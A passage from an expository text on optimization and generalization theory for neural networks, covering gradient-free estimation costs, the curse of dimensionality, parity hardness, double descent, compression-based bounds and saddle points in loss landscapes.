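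g = [(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ] · u.

As μ shrinks, the fraction approaches the slope along u, which is ∇f·u. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient, of length G, lies along the first one, then g = G·u₁·u. The first coordinate of g averages G, because u₁² averages 1, and its other coordinates average 0, so the estimate equals the gradient on average.

The estimate g is also extremely noisy. Its squared length is G²u₁²(u₁² + … + u_d²). The fourth power of a standard Gaussian number averages 3, so the first term contributes 3G² on average and each of the other d − 1 terms contributes G². The mean squared length is therefore (d + 2)G², and the variance is (d + 1)G². In 7 billion dimensions, the root-mean-square length of the estimate is about 83,700 times the length of the gradient, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. This calculation holds for every differentiable loss, because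 the randomness comes from u.

The descent lemma turns this noise into a number of steps. After a step of −hg, the loss changes on average by at most

−hG² + (L/2)h²(d + 2)G².

The best choice is h = 1/(L(d + 2)), which lowers the loss by G²/(2L(d + 2)) on average. Gradient descent guarantees a decrease d + 2 times as large per step, so the random method needs about d + 2 times as many steps for the same guarantee. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved similar bounds, with slightly different constants, for minimizing convex functions and for reaching a point with a small gradient on non-convex ones, in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017).

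Nesterov tested the theory on a quadratic function that links each variable to its neighbours in a chain. Gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach the finest accuracy tested. The random method needed about 31,055 blocks of n steps to reach the same accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, where n is the number of variables. That is about 4n times as many steps, and Nesterov attributed the factor of 4 to a cautious step size.

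Averaging the estimates from m random directions divides the excess by m, so it takes about d directions to get close to the true gradient. Nudging one weight at a time takes a similar amount of work, d + 1 evaluations. Some deterministic methods have worse guarantees. *Complexity results and active-set identification of a derivative-free method for bound-constrained problems* (2024) gives an upper bound of order d²/ε² on the number of evaluations for a method that tests up to 2d points in each round.

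For convex functions with kinks, no deterministic algorithm that uses only exact function values can avoid the factor of d, apart from logarithms. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proved that reaching an error of order 1/√d takes at least about d²/log d evaluations, while an algorithm with gradients needs about d queries. A method from 1996 comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof of the lower bound, which has been checked in the proof-checking language Lean.

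Noise makes searching without gradients harder, because it can hide the small difference in loss that a nudge produces. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that after T evaluations in d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ, the worst-case error is at least of order σ√(d/T). The proof uses bowl-shaped functions that curve equally in every direction, each with its lowest point at one of at least 2^(d/8) corners of a small cube. Identifying the right corner takes on the order of d bits of information. To reach an error η, the algorithm has to distinguish functions whose values differ by about η, and one noisy evaluation yields only about (η/σ)² bits, so T must be at least of order dσ²/η². For 7 billion weights and an error one tenth of σ, that is 700 billion evaluations, up to a constant factor.

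Part of the noise cancels if the algorithm can evaluate two settings on the same random data. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that with such pairs, minimizing a convex function takes on the order of d/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε² using gradients. With a single evaluation per random sample, the number of steps is at least of order d²/ε². With m evaluations per sample, it falls to order d/(mε²), matching the gradient rate when m reaches d. In general, no algorithm with the same information can do better by more than a constant factor.

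### Where training may depart from the worst case

Equal curvature in every direction is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. The descent lemma charges a sideways movement as if every direction had the largest curvature L. On a quadratic bowl with Hessian H, one can compute the average charge exactly, and the factor d + 2 becomes at most

tr(H)/L + 2,

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures over all principal directions. If all the curvatures are equal, this is d + 2 again. If a thousand directions share the same curvature and the rest are flat, it is 1,002, however many flat directions there are. Averaging 30 random directions per step would reduce it to about 34. The estimate of the gradient is as noisy as before, but noise along a flat direction does not raise the loss. In Nesterov's chain function the curvatures add up to 2n and none exceeds 4, so the ratio is at least n/2 and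 the dimension is a real cost.

Evolution strategies can fine-tune a language model's billions of weights with about 30 random changes per step. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this works because the loss around a pretrained model curves in only a few directions. The paper does not measure the Hessian's eigenvalues, so its evidence is indirect. The calculation above assumes that evaluations are exact and that flat directions stay flat however far the weights drift.

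Concentrated curvature does not weaken the bound of Duchi and colleagues in the same way, because their hard functions are linear and have no curvature. These functions are hard because the average slope may point in any of d directions, while a pair of evaluations gives only two combinations of a sample's d components. If an algorithm knew in advance a k-dimensional subspace that contained the slope, it could search only there, and k would replace d.

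The number of steps also depends on the starting point. These bounds allow the minimum to be anywhere within a distance R of the start. For functions whose slope is at most G, the number of steps in the paired setting is of order d(RG/ε)². Fine-tuning begins at weights that earlier training has already brought to a low loss, so a good solution may be much closer than it would be from a random start. If R were a hundred times smaller, the number of steps would fall by a factor of 10,000, but this would offset only part of a factor of 7 billion, leaving a factor of 700,000.

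## Input dimension, parameter count and how much data is needed

Estimating a gradient from loss values gets harder as the number of weights grows, but the amount of data needed for learning depends on other quantities. In the classical theory it depends on the number of inputs, written d from here on. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, whether the network that classifies it has a thousand weights or a trillion.

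### The classical rate

Suppose a researcher has noisy measurements of an unknown function at n random points in a d-dimensional cube. A simple way to estimate the function is to divide the cube into cells of side h and average the measurements in each cell. If the function's slope is bounded, its value varies by about h within a cell, which adds about h² to the squared error. A cell contains about nh^d points, so the noise adds about 1/(nh^d). Smaller cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The total is smallest when h is about n^(−1/(2+d)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(2+d)).

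If the function has s bounded derivatives, fitting a polynomial in each cell improves this to

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) proves that no method has a better worst-case rate. For s = 1, halving the error takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as much data, which is 4 times as much for d = 2 and 2^501, or about 10^151, times as much for d = 1,000. Smoothness can compensate, since a function of 1,000 inputs with 500 bounded derivatives again needs only 4 times the data, but few people would assume a real task is that smooth. The constant in front of the rate also depends on d, as *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) points out.

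The theorem covers every method, including neural networks. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) concludes that a faster rate requires stronger assumptions about the function. Language poses a similar problem. With 150,000 possible tokens there are about 6 × 10^51 sequences of ten tokens, so a table of what follows each one would stay almost entirely empty after trillions of tokens of training text. Since networks do predict text and classify images, the data or the targets must have structure that the worst case lacks.

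### Data near a low-dimensional surface

According to the *manifold hypothesis*, real high-dimensional data lie on or near surfaces of far fewer dimensions. Photographs of a cup may differ in all 3,072 pixel values, but a few numbers describing the camera's position and the lighting account for most of the differences.

If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, a cell of side h around a data point contains about nh^k examples instead of nh^d. The same compromise then gives an error of order n^(−2s/(2s+k)), and the empty cells add no error. With s = 1 and k = 10, halving the error takes 64 times the data, whatever the number of pixels. The method doesn't have to find the surface. According to *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014), several regression techniques that work in the full input space reach this rate without being given k or the function's smoothness.

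Needing 64 times as much data for each halving is still a large requirement, so a low-dimensional surface is probably only part of the explanation. The hypothesis is also about input space and does not imply that trained weights lie near a low-dimensional surface in parameter space. The intrinsic dimension of training is a separate measurement.

### Targets built from small pieces

The target can also be simpler than its number of inputs suggests. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied functions as sums of waves and measured each function by a constant C, the total strength of its waves weighted by their frequency. On a ball of radius r, a network with one hidden layer of m units can approximate the function with a squared error of at most (2rC)²/m, for any input dimension d. A method that combines m functions fixed in advance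 has a worst-case squared error of at least order m^(−2/d). When d = 1,000, halving the bound takes twice as many network units but 2^500 times as many fixed functions.

The proof writes the target as an average over an infinite population of units and draws m of them at random. The mean squared error of a random average falls as 1/m in any dimension, as in Monte Carlo integration. A fixed list of functions does worse because the number of different waves of the same frequency grows exponentially with the dimension, and the list has to include nearly all of them, whereas a network can adjust its units to the waves in the target.

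The dimension can still enter through C, which may grow exponentially with d, but Barron lists many functions for which it grows only like √d or d. With N examples, the bound on the squared error is of order C√((d/N) log N), so for these functions the amount of data needed grows polynomially with d instead of exponentially. But the bound applies to the best-fitting network, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds an accurate one in polynomial time.

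Deep networks can exploit another kind of structure. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the example

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))),

a tree of seven functions with two inputs each. A network with one hidden layer needs of order ε^(−d/s) units to approximate an arbitrary function of d variables to accuracy ε. A deep network whose connections include the tree needs about (d − 1)ε^(−2/s). For eight inputs, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million units against 700, up to constants. The exponent contains the number of inputs to each piece instead of the total.

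This structure is very common. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many pieces, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. They unroll the computation into a circuit. Each step of a simple computer depends on only a few symbols, so gates with a few inputs can reproduce it, and there are polynomially many steps. Poggio gives another proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, and replaces each gate with a small network.

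So a network of reasonable size can represent any rule that a computer can apply efficiently. Because the theorem covers all of these rules, it cannot explain why networks learn some and not others. Encryption is efficient to compute but is designed so that nobody can work out the key from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing a 1986 result that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert).

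### Where the curse returns

The standard hard case is the *parity* function. Each input is +1 or −1, and the output is the product of the inputs in some subset S. A parity of eight inputs is the tree of Poggio and colleagues with multiplication at every node. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses parities of any size as targets. These are simple trees, but gradient descent, in its standard theoretical model, cannot learn them in polynomially many steps.

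Few examples are needed to determine S, but finding it can take a lot of computation. If S consists of 3 inputs out of 1,000, there are about 166 million possibilities. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 40 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound of order d^k on the number of noisy statistical queries needed to find a subset of k out of d inputs, which here is of order a billion. These queries return averages over the data, as a gradient does. An algorithm that solves linear equations can find S quickly if the labels are exact, even for large subsets, but gradient descent does not work that way.

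Shoshani and Shamir (2025) showed in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* why it is hard to train a network with one hidden layer of relu units to compute a parity of |S| relevant inputs, even though |S| + 1 units are enough to express it. The gradient for a unit depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is on. For random Gaussian weights and no constant terms, the mean square of this correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4), so for 200 relevant inputs its typical size is below 4 × 10^−11. Training with a little random noise added at each step then amounts to a random walk and takes exponentially many steps to make real progress.

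Some weight settings do have a large gradient, including the one with weight 1 on every input in S and 0 elsewhere. Training does not find these exceptions because the gradient almost everywhere else is too small to lead there. In this case, the generic claim about random weights still holds for the network after training has started.

How hard a target is to learn also depends on the distribution of the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all d inputs if the initial weights are random signs, +1 or −1. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents this.

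Smooth targets without further structure are also hard to train on. Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, analysed networks with one hidden layer in the "mean-field" regime, which treats the units as a probability distribution that changes during training. For some targets with s derivatives, where s is below d/2, the error cannot fall faster than t^(−4s/(d−2s)) with training time t. With s = 1 and d = 1,000, halving the error at that rate multiplies the training time by about 2^250. The bound holds for any width and any number of examples. Only networks with very large weights can approximate these targets, and the weights grow slowly during training.

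Practical tasks are presumably easier because their pieces can be learned one at a time. Danhofer and colleagues mention "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term helps training to find the next. They also argue that a composed function can be learned from examples of its intermediate steps if each of its pieces can be learned, and written text often contains such steps. It is an open question how much of the success of language models this explains.

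### Why counting parameters is a poor measure of capacity

According to classical statistics, a model with more parameters than examples can fit anything, including noise, and so should predict badly on new data. This reasoning uses the number of parameters as a measure of *capacity*, the variety of functions a model can fit.

The number of parameters is a flawed measure of how much data a network needs, because it can grow without changing the function the network computes. For example, a relu unit with input weights w and output weight a computes the same function as a thousand copies with input weights w and output weight a/1000, which together have a thousand times as many parameters. With the copies, the norm of the input weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is √1000 times larger and the norm of the output weights is √1000 times smaller, so their product is unchanged.

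In the 1990s Peter Bartlett proved bounds for classifiers in which the size of the weights matters more than their number. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, apply this idea to compositional targets, which are functions built by composing simpler pieces. Earlier guarantees for these targets required fewer parameters than examples. Huang and colleagues instead limit a product of weight sizes, with one factor per layer, and allow the network to have any width. The amount of data needed then grows exponentially only with the number of inputs to each piece.

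*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which every image in a standard training set had a random label. With unchanged settings, stochastic gradient descent still fitted the training set perfectly. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the error was 90%, the same as guessing. The same kind of network predicts well when the labels are real.

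Any measure of capacity that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples gives the same value for random labels as for real ones. If that value is large enough to allow for the network's failure to generalize from random labels, it cannot explain its success with real ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the classical explanation of good generalization, because the learning algorithm generalizes without having a simple class of models.

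### Double descent

Test error sometimes falls as a model grows, then rises, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*. The peak usually lies near the point where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

Linear regression with Gaussian inputs shows why. Suppose there are n = 100 examples, p parameters, and label noise of variance 1, and choose the smallest weights that fit best. The noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the expected test error if p is below 99, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above 101:

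| Parameters | Test error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near p = 100 there is essentially one exact fit, and it needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 parameters there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over many directions. The total error need not fall as much as the error from noise, because that fit can miss part of the signal.

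*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that double descent occurs in random forests as well as deep networks. It attributes the second descent to a fall in effective dimensionality, because larger models can be more compressible while fitting the data equally well. Another explanation it gives is that good solutions fill a larger volume in bigger models.

Test loss does not always fall below its first minimum during the second descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators that learn to remove noise, and their test loss settled above that minimum after the peak. The networks had memorized their training set, and a generator that fits its training set exactly reproduces the training images.

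The peak can also appear as training time or the amount of data changes. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) found that double descent took many more passes through the data to appear in text models that repair corrupted passages than in ones that predict the next token. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show a peak, and suggests that the usual training practices, such as stopping early, may remove it.

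### Counting bits instead of parameters

A trained model's capacity can also be measured by the length of the shortest file that describes it. There are at most 2^L files of L bits. Any one model chosen before seeing the data is very unlikely to look much better on n independent examples than it really is, and allowing for 2^L candidates costs only L ln 2. With probability 1 − δ, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

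Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where Δ is the range of the loss. The number of weights does not appear.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first non-trivial bounds of this kind for language models by treating each document as one example. Because there are so few documents, the models had to be severely compressed, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the compressed models generated ungrammatical text. That paper treated each token as an example instead and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

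Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) work through a typical case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, with 20 training tokens and 3 bits of storage per weight. The training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the bound adds about 1.8, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. This guarantee is loose, but far better than the 11 nats of random guessing among 50,000 tokens. It covers newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training text, so it is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

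Storing a fixed number of bits per weight still makes the file grow with the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate texts, a teacher model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting point and random seed can rebuild the trained student from the list of picks, which takes few bits to store when the two models nearly agree.

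By this measure, larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. At 20 tokens per weight, the code came to about 1 bit per weight, and the bound tightened as the models grew. When Qiu and colleagues repeated a dataset of 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, which matches the usual onset of memorization. The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher.

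### Tokens and parameters in pretraining

Whether a language model has more parameters than data depends on what counts as a data point. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It outperformed the older Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, for the same amount of computation. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per weight. Finzi and colleagues note that many open models are trained on more than 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

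The comparison reverses when the data is counted in documents instead of tokens. Finzi and colleagues say that modern language models have hundreds of times as many weights as training documents. Huang and colleagues say that GPT-4 and similar models have vastly more parameters than training samples, which is plausible if samples are documents but not if they are tokens. The simplest theorems require independent samples, and documents are closer to independent than tokens, which depend on other tokens in the same document. But each token is a separate prediction that the model has to get right.

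Many theorems about networks with more parameters than data assume that training reaches zero loss, and describe which of the infinitely many exact fits it selects. Pretraining does not reach zero loss, since text is partly unpredictable, and the loss stays near 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. If the remaining loss is all due to chance, memorizing the text's unpredictable part at 20 tokens per weight would take about 58 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits usually used to store one. Most of the text is also used in training only once or a few times. The exact fits these theorems describe may therefore not exist for a pretraining run.

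In fine-tuning, a model can have far more weights than training tokens. Ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each make 10 million tokens, so a model with 7 billion weights has 700 weights per token and may well be able to fit every token exactly. But the theorems usually assume that training starts from random or very small weights, and they measure complexity by the size of the weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant quantity is more likely to be how far, and in which directions, the weights move.

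## Local minima and saddle points

Gradient descent on a smooth loss can stall only near a *critical point*, where the gradient is zero. If all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive there, the loss curves upward in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are negative and others positive, it is a saddle point, like the origin of x² − y², and the loss falls along the directions of negative curvature. A local minimum far above the lowest achievable loss would trap gradient descent, while a saddle point might only delay it. According to a popular argument, almost all critical points in high dimensions are saddle points, so bad minima are not a practical problem for large networks.

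### Counting signs

A critical point in N dimensions is a minimum if all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If each sign were an independent coin flip, this would happen with probability 2^−N, which is about 10^−30 for a hundred weights. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) gave a version of this argument in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, in which the chance that all the eigenvalues are positive shrinks exponentially as N grows.

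The signs of the eigenvalues are not independent, however, even when the matrix is random. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off the diagonal has eigenvalues m ± √(s² + b²), where m = (a + c)/2 and s = (a − c)/2. Both are positive only if m is larger than √(s² + b²). If a, b and c are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the variance is 1 for a and c and 1/2 for b, then m, s and b are also independent Gaussians, all with the same variance. The point (m, s, b) is therefore equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both eigenvalues are positive when it lies inside a cone with a half-angle of 45 degrees, which covers 14.6% of all directions. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, both would be positive 25% of the time.

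The two eigenvalues are equal only if s and b are both zero, so they rarely come close to each other. This repulsion has a much larger effect in bigger matrices. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that all N eigenvalues of such a matrix are positive with probability of about

e^(−0.2747 N²),

where the constant is (ln 3)/4. They treated the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line, which repel each other while a spring pulls each one towards zero. Left alone, the charges spread evenly on both sides of zero. Forcing them all onto the positive side squeezes every pair closer together, and the number of pairs grows like N². For a hundred dimensions the formula gives about 10^−1,190, against 10^−30 for coin flips. Simulations of matrices up to about 30 × 30 gave a constant of 0.2755.

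### Height and the share of negative directions

Even in a random landscape, the Hessian at a critical point differs from a matrix of this kind. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied Gaussian fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend only on distance. In such a field, the curvatures along different axes share a random component, so the Hessian behaves like a random matrix with one extra random number added to every diagonal entry. That number shifts all the eigenvalues up or down together. They can therefore all become positive without being squeezed, and the N² penalty does not apply.

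In units where the eigenvalues extend 2 on either side of their centre, the common shift has a variance of about 1/N, so a shift of 2, just enough to make every eigenvalue positive, has a probability of about e^(−2N). Critical points are also more common where the Hessian has a large determinant, because a small box contains a zero of the gradient only if the gradient at its centre is close enough to zero, and a wider range of values is close enough when the gradient changes faster across the box. This raises the expected number of minima by a factor of e^N. Minima therefore make up about e^(−N) of the critical points in a Gaussian field, or 10^−43 for a hundred dimensions. The coin-flip estimate rests on a false assumption, but it is far closer to this figure than the estimate from an unshifted random matrix.

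The shift also depends on the height of the critical point, because low values in a Gaussian field tend to go with upward curvature. Bray and Dean showed that the typical shift is proportional to how far the point lies below the field's average. At the average height, half of the directions have negative curvature. This share falls to about 20% halfway between the average and a certain lower threshold, and to 1.9% nine-tenths of the way down. Below the threshold, almost all critical points are minima. In high dimension, critical points at the same height have nearly the same share, so they lie along a single curve on a plot of height against share.

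Minima can still be numerous in absolute terms, depending on the volume of the region. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved that in a ball below a critical radius, the expected number of critical points with any fixed number of negative directions falls exponentially with the dimension. Above that radius, it grows exponentially. In still larger balls, the lowest critical points form layers. The bottom layer contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddle points with one negative direction, and so on upwards.

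Gradient descent does not pick critical points at random, so even a correct count of saddle points per minimum is not enough to work out how likely training is to end badly. Training could pass any number of saddle points and still end in a minimum. The outcome then depends on the loss at each minimum and how much of the parameter space leads to it. The Gaussian-field prediction about the loss at minima is therefore more useful than the one about the number of saddle points. If nearly all minima have similar, low loss, it matters little which one training reaches.

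### Do networks follow the same curve?

Dauphin and colleagues tested this prediction on small networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, both shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. To find critical points of every kind, they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient's component along each principal direction by the curvature there. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so the method can converge to a saddle point or a maximum as readily as to a minimum. For the digits, they started 100 searches near the paths of earlier training runs and another 100 from random weights. For the photographs, they started from networks trained for different lengths of time.

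They then plotted the error at each point against the share of negative eigenvalues. The points lay along a rising curve, as in a Gaussian field. The eigenvalues did not have the distribution the theory predicts, and many of them were close to zero.

Eigenvalues near zero cause serious problems for Newton's method. If the gradient lies entirely along directions without curvature, the method has no useful step, even though the gradient is not zero. Frye, Simon and colleagues call such places gradient-flat in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020). The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has one at x = √2, where its curvature is zero. The slope there is about 3.3, smaller than at any nearby point. A search that accepts only small steps that reduce the slope can settle there, although the only critical point is at x = −3.

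Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for critical points with a modern version of Newton's method, on a network that learned to reproduce digits of 4 by 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% had probably found one, 28% had ended in a gradient-flat region, and the rest had done neither. Plotting the flattest point from each run still produced the familiar rising curve, although most of those points were not critical. The few that probably were critical did not follow the curve. Their loss equalled that of a network with all its weights set to zero, and only a small share of their directions had negative curvature.

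Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical. Their curve may therefore describe places where Newton's method slows down, so it is weak evidence about critical points. Frye and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, whose Hessians have more eigenvalues near zero.

### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, offered a theoretical reason why the loss surfaces of networks might resemble random landscapes. The output of a relu network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, if every unit on the path is on. With H layers of weights, the output is thus a polynomial of degree H in the weights, whose terms switch on and off. Physicists use random polynomials of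 this kind to model spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact irregularly.

A network's loss function is equivalent to the Hamiltonian of a spherical spin glass only under strong assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues treated the inputs on different paths as independent Gaussian numbers, although in a real network every path that starts at the same pixel has the same input. They assumed that each path is active with the same probability, regardless of the data and the weights. They also assumed that a much smaller set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the connections, could replace the full set, and they fixed the sum of the squared weights. They called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

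Under these assumptions the loss is a Gaussian field on a sphere. Earlier work on spin glasses had proved that all critical points of such a field with a fixed number of negative directions lie in layers within a band just above the global minimum. Azaïs and Delmas later found the same kind of layers in flat space. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent descends to the band and finds only good minima there.

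To test the theory, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 units, on 10-by-10-pixel images of digits. The test losses became more alike as the width grew, as did the minima in their spin-glass simulations. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it over the alternatives, since any theory in which wider networks train more reliably would predict the same result. The theory also describes training loss, not test loss, and the correlation between the two fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500.

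The derivation removes almost all dependence on the data. The labels drop out under one of the two losses that Choromanska and colleagues consider, and only add a constant under the other. A network trained to read digits would therefore have the same landscape as one trained on random labels, but the landscapes differed qualitatively in the earlier comparison of digit tasks with randomized data.

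In the Gaussian fields that Azaïs and Delmas study, with probability one, no critical point has a Hessian with a zero eigenvalue. The loss landscapes of relu networks are among the probability-zero exceptions, because one can rescale a relu unit's weights without changing the function. Any critical point with a working unit therefore belongs to a continuous family of critical points with equal loss, and its Hessian, where it exists, has zero eigenvalues.

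### Bad minima that training reaches

The small network described earlier, with both units switched off, is stuck at a bad local minimum, but that minimum is degenerate because the loss is flat along six of the seven axes. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found bad minima where the loss curves upward in every direction. Their target network summed the outputs of k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and they trained a second network of the same form to imitate it on Gaussian inputs. A perfect solution always exists, since the second network can copy the target's weights.

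Safran and Shamir used a computer to prove that bad minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, then proved that a true minimum lay nearby. Suppose that at the final point the gradient is at most ε, every curvature is at least λ, and a bound on the third derivatives limits how fast the curvature can change. At a distance t, the loss is then higher than at that point by at least about λt²/2 − εt, minus a correction of order t³. If ε is small enough, this increase is positive everywhere on some small sphere around the point, so the loss must have a minimum inside the sphere. The calculations used exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

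Gradient descent also reaches these minima often. For each network size, it was run from 1,000 random starts, and it ended in a bad minimum in 0.3% of runs for k = 6, 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20. The k = 20 network has N = 400 weights, so if the chance of getting trapped equaled the e^(−N) share of minima in a Gaussian field, it would be about 10^−174.

Safran and Shamir showed that these minima persist when any number of dimensions is added to the inputs. Random target vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so almost every random target of these sizes also has bad minima.

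Making the network slightly larger helped far more. With one more unit than the target, the share of bad runs fell from 34.6% to 0.1% for k = 10 and from 93.4% to 49.1% for k = 19. With two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima in networks of up to 20 units.

Large networks can still have bad local minima. Frye and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Tian Ding, Dawei Li and Ruoyu Sun that such minima exist for almost all network architectures and datasets, including networks large enough to fit their training data exactly. The proof does not show how often training ends in them, because a minimum may attract only a tiny share of starting points.

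### Escaping from saddle points

Near a saddle point, the loss along a direction with curvature −γ is −γy²/2, where y is the distance from the saddle in that direction. A gradient step of size h multiplies y by 1 + hγ, so unless y is zero, it grows exponentially and gradient descent eventually leaves the saddle. In 2016 Jason Lee and colleagues proved that if the curvature of the loss is bounded and the steps are small enough, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a saddle point with at least one direction of negative curvature have zero volume. This result applies to training because developers draw the initial weights at random.

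Leaving a saddle point can still take a long time. With h = 0.01, growing from y = 10^−6 to y = 1 takes about 1,400 steps when γ = 1 and about 138,000 when γ = 0.01. The theorem does not limit the escape time. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in the dimension, even from an ordinary random start. On the functions they constructed, gradient descent passes one saddle point after another, and each escape takes longer than the last.

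Small random changes to the weights keep gradient descent from getting stuck near saddle points. Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2017 that if gradient descent adds such a change whenever the gradient becomes small, it reaches a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature. The number of steps this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension, because movement along the escape direction grows exponentially. In 7 billion dimensions, only about 1/83,700 of a random change's length points along the escape direction, but with step size h = 0.01 and curvature −γ = −1 in that direction, about 1,100 steps make up for this factor.

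These results do not cover saddle points whose escape directions have zero curvature, where the loss falls only through higher-order terms. Frye and colleagues suspect that some saddle points of real networks are like this.

Slow training is also hard to interpret. When stochastic gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0 on a network with seven hidden layers, Dauphin and colleagues switched to a method that divides each gradient component by the absolute value of the curvature. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69, and they took this as a sign that a saddle point had caused the stall. But the method also speeds up progress along a gentle slope with little curvature, so the improvement does not show that a saddle point was present.

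### What extra width changes

Safran and Shamir's extra units fit a result that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved in 2000. That result is central to the explanation of why wide networks are easy to train in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026). Suppose a network with one hidden layer is at a local minimum, and one of its units contributes a·σ(w·x) to the output, where σ is a smooth function. Splitting that unit into two copies with the same input weights w and the output weights γa and (1 − γ)a leaves the function unchanged and the gradient zero for every value of γ, so the old minimum becomes a line of critical points in the wider network.

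The two copies can now move apart. Shift the input weights of one by (1 − γ)δ and those of the other by −γδ. Their first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ,

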